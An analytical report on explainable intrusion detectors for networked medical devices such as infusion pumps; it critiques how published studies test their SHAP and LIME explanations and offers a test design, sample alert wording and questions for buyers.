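*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a study outside security, found that people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more than a group that saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis found that much of the added reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

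### Why trust ratings are weak evidence

An explanation can score well on a satisfaction survey even if the analyst then makes the wrong decision. Suppose a server move caused the pump's burst of traffic. The console shows that the pump is sending 80 times its usual number of packets and that 90% are connection requests. The analyst finds this explanation clear and convincing, gives it the top rating, and has the pump disconnected while it is delivering a drug.

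A useful explanation raises trust in correct alerts and lowers trust in false ones, but an average trust rating doesn't measure whether it did both. In Singh and colleagues' study, ratings of trust in the explanations fell slightly, from 5.23 to 4.95, in the condition where accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. Rajhans reports a "trust calibration" score, but it comes from a questionnaire that measured how much people trusted the system, not whether that trust was justified.

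Analysts' confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether they understand an alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts to judge six past cases from their own security operations centre, without AI. The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, but gave a correct reason for only 22 of those 60 decisions. Those with high confidence or long experience didn't reliably give good reasons. In one case of routine developer traffic, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Many also complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the device inventory.

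Four of the six cases were harmless, so someone who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%. This is one reason to ask participants to explain their decisions as well as counting the correct ones.

### Running a sound test

A vendor or a large hospital could test explanations as follows:

1. Collect alerts with known causes, such as replayed attacks, a drug-library update and a moved server. Agree on the labels first. Moosmann and colleagues list one case as a trivial false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have sent that traffic. A third label, "harmless but needs fixing", would cover such cases.
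2. Include attacks that the detector missed and harmless records that it flagged, with the explanations it really produced for them.
3. Divide the participants at random into three groups. One sees only the traffic data, one also sees the detector's verdict, and one sees the data, the verdict and the explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation.
4. Record each person's decision, time, confidence and reason before revealing the answer.
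5. Score the cases where the detector was right separately from those where it was wrong.

A fourth group could see explanations taken from other alerts. If these helped as much as the real ones, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, defines two errors that suit the scoring. Over-reliance means following a wrong suggestion into a wrong decision, and under-reliance means ignoring a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly. When the only choices are "attack" and "harmless", the rates are

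over-reliance = (wrong verdicts followed) / (all wrong verdicts)

under-reliance = (correct verdicts rejected) / (all correct verdicts)

The group without verdicts is the baseline, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. In Bono's trial, over-reliance on wrong "harmless" verdicts was 46%, which was 29 percentage points above the control group's rate.

Small trials can detect only large effects. If each person sees one wrong verdict, a trial needs about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 46% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 per group. Showing each person several wrong verdicts reduces the number of people needed, but showing too many would teach them to distrust the detector.

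Attacks are also much more common in a trial than on a ward, so participants are probably more alert than they would be at work. With management's approval, a hospital could follow up by adding a few replayed attacks to the console during ordinary shifts. The clinical engineers would need to know in advance, so that nobody disconnects a real pump because of a replayed alert.

### Writing the pump alert for three readers

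None of the studies above tested explanations on clinical engineers or ward staff, so they can't support the claims about these readers in some papers on medical detectors. Georgiades and Hussain (2025), in *An Explainable AI Approach for Interpretable Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection*, describe their framework for medical devices as "accessible to both technical and non-technical stakeholders". Their method has six stages, from collecting data to producing SHAP plots and similar charts, but none involves testing the explanations with those stakeholders.

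For the pump, a SHAP chart would show only three bars, for packet rate, SYN share and the unfamiliar destination. The versions below are invented, as are the bed and ward numbers. They assume that the console can look up the device in the hospital's inventory. The analyst's version could read:

> At 14:02, the infusion pump at bed 12 in ward 4 sent 24,000 packets in a minute, against its usual 300, and 21,600 of them were connection requests. It also contacted a new address. The detector reacted mainly to the packet rate and would not have alerted at the usual rate. Its training data contained no pumps of this model. Possible causes include malware, a retry fault and a forged address. Staff should check the switch port, the destination of the requests and today's maintenance log. The pump may be treating a patient, so they should call clinical engineering before isolating it.

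This keeps the model's reason but adds the values behind it, the detector's blind spot and the checks that could separate the three causes. The clinical engineer needs less about the model and more about the device:

> The pump at bed 12, ward 4, has been attempting about 360 network connections a second since 14:02. Has anyone moved a server, changed a network setting or worked on this pump today? Is there a fault or failed update in its log? Security can block the new address and leave the pump's link to its drug-library server open. Before we disconnect it from the network completely, please confirm that it will keep infusing while offline and arrange a replacement.

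The ward nurse doesn't need to know about packets or scores:

> The pump at bed 12 may have a network fault or a security problem. We don't yet know whether this affects the dose. Please check the patient now, and compare the drug and rate on the screen with the prescription. If anything is wrong, follow the ward's procedure for a faulty pump. Otherwise, leave the pump running and don't unplug it. Clinical engineering will call you about a replacement.

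The engineer or the manufacturer's manual can show whether the pump works offline, but only the ward staff can confirm that a patient depends on it at that moment. The message should also give the number on the pump's label, because an out-of-date inventory could send the nurse to the wrong bed.

The advice on isolating a device needs particular care. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees considered suggested actions riskier than general explanations, because a wrong action can make matters worse. Another worked from playbooks, sets of approved responses that managers regularly reviewed. Because a language model shouldn't generate its own advice on whether a nurse may unplug a pump, a hospital could write a playbook for each type of device, have clinicians and engineers approve it, and let the console fill in only the facts.

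These messages need testing too, with a different measure of success for each reader. The analyst should identify the cause, and the engineer should choose a form of isolation that keeps treatment going. For the nurse, a simulated ward exercise could measure how quickly they check the right patient and whether the infusion continues safely, since they don't have to decide whether there has been an attack. The exercise should include some alerts with harmless causes and one message that names the wrong bed.

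## Judging published medical-device detectors against the requirements

Researchers usually call a medical-device detector explainable once they have applied SHAP or LIME to it. *Explainable Intrusion Detection for Internet of Medical Things* (Memon, Wiil and Shaikh, 2023) compared ten models on simulated MQTT traffic and applied LIME to the best one to "increase human interpretability". Six later studies used more varied methods, but most did little to test their explanations.

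### Six detectors and their false alarms

In *XAI-XGBoost*, Hosain and Çakmak (2025) trained XGBoost on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, the small dataset that combines network traffic with patient measurements. They used SHAP to explain the model as a whole and LIME to explain one record.

The other five studies used CICIoMT2024:

- *Enhancing IoMT Security with Explainable Machine Learning* compared a random forest with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and explained both with SHAP and LIME.
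- Berrezzek, Djellali and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Hybrid Feature Selection for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Medical Things*, also used SHAP before training, to help choose 13 of the 40 features for a LightGBM detector.
- Khan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Feature-Group-Aware Cross-Attentive Expert Fusion for IoMT Intrusion Detection*, divided the features into five groups, such as timing and packet size, and trained a small "expert" network on each. Another component, the gate, gives each expert a weight for each record.
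- D'Ambrosio, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoMT*, worked from the original packet captures. They gave two neural networks six header fields from each of the first ten packets in a connection.
- Kalakoti, Nomm and Bahsi (2024), in *Explainable Transformer-based Intrusion Detection in Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) Networks*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Their abstract contains no accuracy figure, so the table leaves the study out.

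| Study | Detector | Accuracy | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosain and Çakmak | XGBoost, 25 features | 99.22% | 1.3% |
| *Enhancing IoMT Security with Explainable Machine Learning* | Random forest | 99.92% | About 1.1% |
| Berrezzek and colleagues | LightGBM, 13 features | 98.5% | About 2.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | Five experts and a gate, six classes | 99.76% | 1.5% |
| D'Ambrosio and colleagues | Convolutional network, six classes | 96.13% | 2.0% of connections |

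The two approximate rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Calculating the random forest's rate also required assuming that its million records had the same mix of attacks and harmless traffic as the full dataset.

At the invented hospital, with 1.44 million records a day, rates of 1.1% to 2.5% would produce about 16,000 to 36,000 false alerts a day, and a buyer would not learn this from any of the accuracy figures.

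Accuracy also understates the effect of using fewer features. Berrezzek and colleagues report that accuracy falls by about one percentage point when the number of features is cut from 40 to 13. By the same calculation, the false-positive rate rises from about 0.4% to 2.5%, which increases false alerts from roughly 5,800 to 36,000 a day. A shorter list of features is easier to read, but an analyst would have six times as many false alerts to review.

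High overall accuracy can also hide poor detection of rare attacks. Khan and colleagues' detector recognised only 61% of spoofing records. The roughly 680 it missed make up 0.04% of the test set, so they barely affect its accuracy of 99.76%.

### What the researchers did to check the explanations

Kalakoti and colleagues came closest to the tests described earlier. They scored SHAP and LIME on faithfulness, sensitivity (how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly) and complexity. They conclude that "both transparency and high performance can be achieved simultaneously". The abstract doesn't give the scores, so a buyer can't tell from it how faithful or stable the explanations were.

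D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared the ten most important inputs for their two networks and found that about 50% to 60% matched. With 60 inputs, two random lists of ten would share about 17% on average. The overlap fell sharply for spoofing, the attack that both networks most often mistook for harmless traffic. Agreement between the lists doesn't prove that either explanation is faithful.

They also used the explanations to shorten the wait before detection. SHAP assigned most of the importance to early packets, especially in the network that reads packets in order, so they retrained both networks on the first five packets alone. The F1 scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and the average wait for enough packets dropped from 31 to 12.6 milliseconds. The shorter wait is a real benefit to a builder, but retraining is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, as Tolay's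 results showed. Without a comparison, such as a network trained on the last five packets, it is also unclear whether SHAP was needed to discover that the first five are enough.

Their explanations cover only connections that the networks classified correctly, so they don't show what causes false alarms.

Khan and colleagues checked whether the feature groups that SHAP ranked highest matched the experts that the gate weighted most heavily. The match varied by traffic type and was relatively poor for harmless traffic. They describe the differences as "complementary class-dependent routing" and the overall result as broadly consistent. If mismatches are treated as complementary rather than as evidence against the explanation, this comparison cannot show that the explanation is wrong.

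The gate's weights are also an incomplete account of the decision. The detector combines two summaries of the experts' outputs, and the gate controls only one, so an expert with a weight near zero can still influence the result through the other. The weights also partly reflect a training penalty for relying heavily on a few experts.

Berrezzek and colleagues say that explainability is "part of the selection itself, not an afterthought". Their formula gives SHAP very little influence:

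selected features = (*A* ∩ *B*) + 95% of (*A* − *B*)

Here *A* is the set picked by the model's own importance ranking, and *B* is the set picked by SHAP. The formula keeps everything the two sets share and 95% of what is only in *A*. SHAP can therefore remove at most about 5% of *A*, and it can't add anything.

*Enhancing IoMT Security with Explainable Machine Learning* measured how long its explanations took. LIME needed 13 seconds for one record, which the paper calls "ultra-fast". At that speed, explaining the 1,450 daily alerts in the earlier example would take more than five hours. SHAP explained 1,000 CatBoost records in 3.5 seconds, so it would explain the same alerts in about five seconds, but the paper still uses LIME for single records.

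### The same suspicious feature in three studies

Three of the studies used CICIoMT2024's ready-made feature tables and named their top features. Inter-arrival time (IAT) came first for every model except CatBoost, but the IAT column seems to contain clock times that reveal how many packets each record covers. Berrezzek and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of "rapid, high-frequency packet patterns", which matches the feature's name but possibly not its contents.

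D'Ambrosio and colleagues avoided this fault by working from the packet captures. In their results, TCP flags were usually the most influential field for harmless traffic, and timing mattered less. Their models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the fault made IAT rank first elsewhere, but it is a good reason to recompute the feature.

Their own detector may use a different shortcut. For denial-of-service traffic, one model relied most on the first packet's time-to-live, which may identify the laboratory's attack machines rather than the attack.

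### Verdicts on five detectors

In the table, "shown" means the study contains a result or example that meets at least the basic requirement. "Claimed only" means the researchers say, or imply in their conclusions, that they meet the requirement, but report no suitable test. The table again leaves out the study by Kalakoti and colleagues because its abstract names the tests without giving the results.

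| Requirement | Hosain and Çakmak | *Enhancing IoMT Security with Explainable Machine Learning* | Berrezzek and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | D'Ambrosio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for the individual alert | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Claimed only |
| 2. Understandable to a named user | Claimed only | Claimed only | Claimed only | Claimed only | Not addressed |
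| 3. Faithful | Claimed only | Claimed only | Claimed only | Claimed only | Claimed only |
| 4. Stable | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 5. Signals when out of its depth | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 6. Names security-relevant behaviour | Claimed only | Not addressed | Claimed only | Claimed only | Not addressed |
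| 7. Time and cost of explanations | Not addressed | Shown | Claimed only | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Only five of the 35 verdicts are "shown", and for four of those the researchers did little more than print explanations of individual records. Nobody tested whether every alert would get a usable explanation.

Two verdicts were close. D'Ambrosio and colleagues checked whether their networks' confidence matched how often they were right, and found an average gap of between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. This calibration helps an analyst interpret a score on familiar traffic, but gives no warning when a new model of pump joins the network. Khan and colleagues deserve credit for including a LIME explanation of a record their detector misclassified, because an explained error is often more useful to someone building a detector than another correct example.

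### One explanation traced to its evidence

Hosain and Çakmak conclude that SHAP and LIME explain the detector's predictions, "enabling transparency and trust in healthcare applications". Their evidence is a SHAP chart for the whole dataset and a LIME list of 15 features for one record. Both come from a detector that reportedly caught 99.91% of attacks.

That detection rate is doubtful. The test set has 2,264 attack records, more than the 2,046 in the entire original dataset. Because attacks were scarce, the researchers increased the number of attack records to 11,417, and the test set is exactly 20% of the enlarged dataset. They must therefore have added the extra attacks before separating training and test records. If the software made random copies, about 99% of the attack records in the test set would have an exact copy in the training set. The paper also mentions synthetic records, which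 would be near-copies. Either way, the detector could score well by memorizing attacks from the training set.

The false-positive rate of 1.3% is more believable, since the number of harmless records hardly changed.

The explanation has a separate problem. LIME's strongest reason is "pSrcLoss <= −0.03", with a value of −0.178. The feature measures the share of packets lost on the way from the source. The researchers rescaled every feature to average zero, so −0.03 is slightly below average. Loss can't be negative, and most connections on a quiet network lose nothing, so the record probably had no packet loss.

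Yet Hosain and Çakmak explain the result by saying that "packet loss may indicate a malicious attack". They make the same mistake with a second feature, interpreting a below-average value as "high data loss in the network". The explanation describes the opposite of what happened in this record, though it sounds reasonable because attacks often disrupt connections.

The paper may also be wrong to treat negative values as evidence of an attack. SHAP and LIME software normally explains the score for class 1, which is "attack" in the paper's results table. Under that convention, a negative value counts against an attack, so low packet loss would have made the record look normal, which is easier to believe. The paper doesn't say which class the values refer to, so readers can't tell which interpretation is correct.

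The researchers could have settled the question by raising the packet loss in this record and running the detector again. If the attack score rose, high loss would be evidence of an attack in this model, and the negative values would be evidence against one. Without that check, an analyst who trusted the published explanation might look for a faulty connection on a device that had lost no packets.

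### How typical these studies are

According to three reviews from 2026, researchers measure detection much more carefully than explanation. Adohinzin and Harrath found that the 53 papers they reviewed consistently reported detection performance, but the two reviewers list explainability, computing efficiency and standard benchmarks among the neglected areas. Fatima and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that many systems do not address real-time use or regulatory compliance.

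For *Trustworthy AI-Powered Intrusion Detection for the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)*, Islam, Datta and Akhter (2026) selected 24 main studies from 5,127 search results. They found that accuracy often exceeded 95%, but few studies evaluated usability or performance in real healthcare settings. The 24 include surveys and papers on blockchain or privacy, so they aren't 24 competing detectors. About 79% of the search results came from Google Scholar, whose relevance ranking may have hidden lesser-known work.

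The reviews' summaries don't count how many papers tested an explanation, so we can't calculate a percentage from them. Quality scores don't show this either. Islam and colleagues gave 20 of their 24 studies at least eight points out of ten, but none of their five criteria covers whether anyone tested the explanations. A study could earn full marks for contributing to explainability, privacy or readiness for use.

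### What the researchers can say in reply

Most of these papers aim to show that a method is feasible, and several state their limits. Hosain and Çakmak report running their detector offline on an ordinary computer, not on medical devices. Berrezzek and colleagues say they have not yet assessed live traffic or running time. D'Ambrosio and colleagues plan to test how well their explanations hold up under attack and to run safer trials on simulated copies of real networks.

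Better data are also hard to get. A hospital can't let researchers flood a pump with network traffic while it is treating a patient, and the hospital's own traffic may contain personal data that it can't publish. Analysts and clinical engineers also have little time for experiments, so it would be unfair to reject an early study for lacking a hospital trial.

This defence doesn't apply to the tests for faithfulness and stability, which need only the detector and the data the researchers already have. SHAP could, for example, explain 1,000 slightly altered records for a CatBoost detector in a few seconds. Researchers who apply SHAP but skip these tests don't yet have grounds to say that the result makes the detector trustworthy.

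### Questions to ask about an "explainable" detector

A buyer or reviewer can ask for specific evidence:

1. What does the console show for a real false alarm and for an attack that the detector missed? Ask for examples that the vendor didn't choose.
2. Which output do the attributions explain, and does a positive value make an attack more or less likely? What traffic do they use for comparison?
3. How far does the score fall when you return the top-ranked features to normal, and how does that compare with features picked at random?
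4. How many of the top five features stay the same after a new run or a 1% change in the traffic?
5. Did you separate the training and test records before copying or creating any attacks? What is the false-positive rate on the original harmless records?
6. What does the top feature measure in its original units, and would the same attack produce that value on our network?
7. What happens when a device model that was missing from the training data downloads a routine update?
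8. Who has used these explanations, and did they make better decisions than people who saw only the verdict, including when the verdict was wrong?
9. How long does one explanation take on the hardware we would install, and can the system keep up during a flood?
10. Will the contract let us repeat these tests on our own copy of the detector after every retraining?
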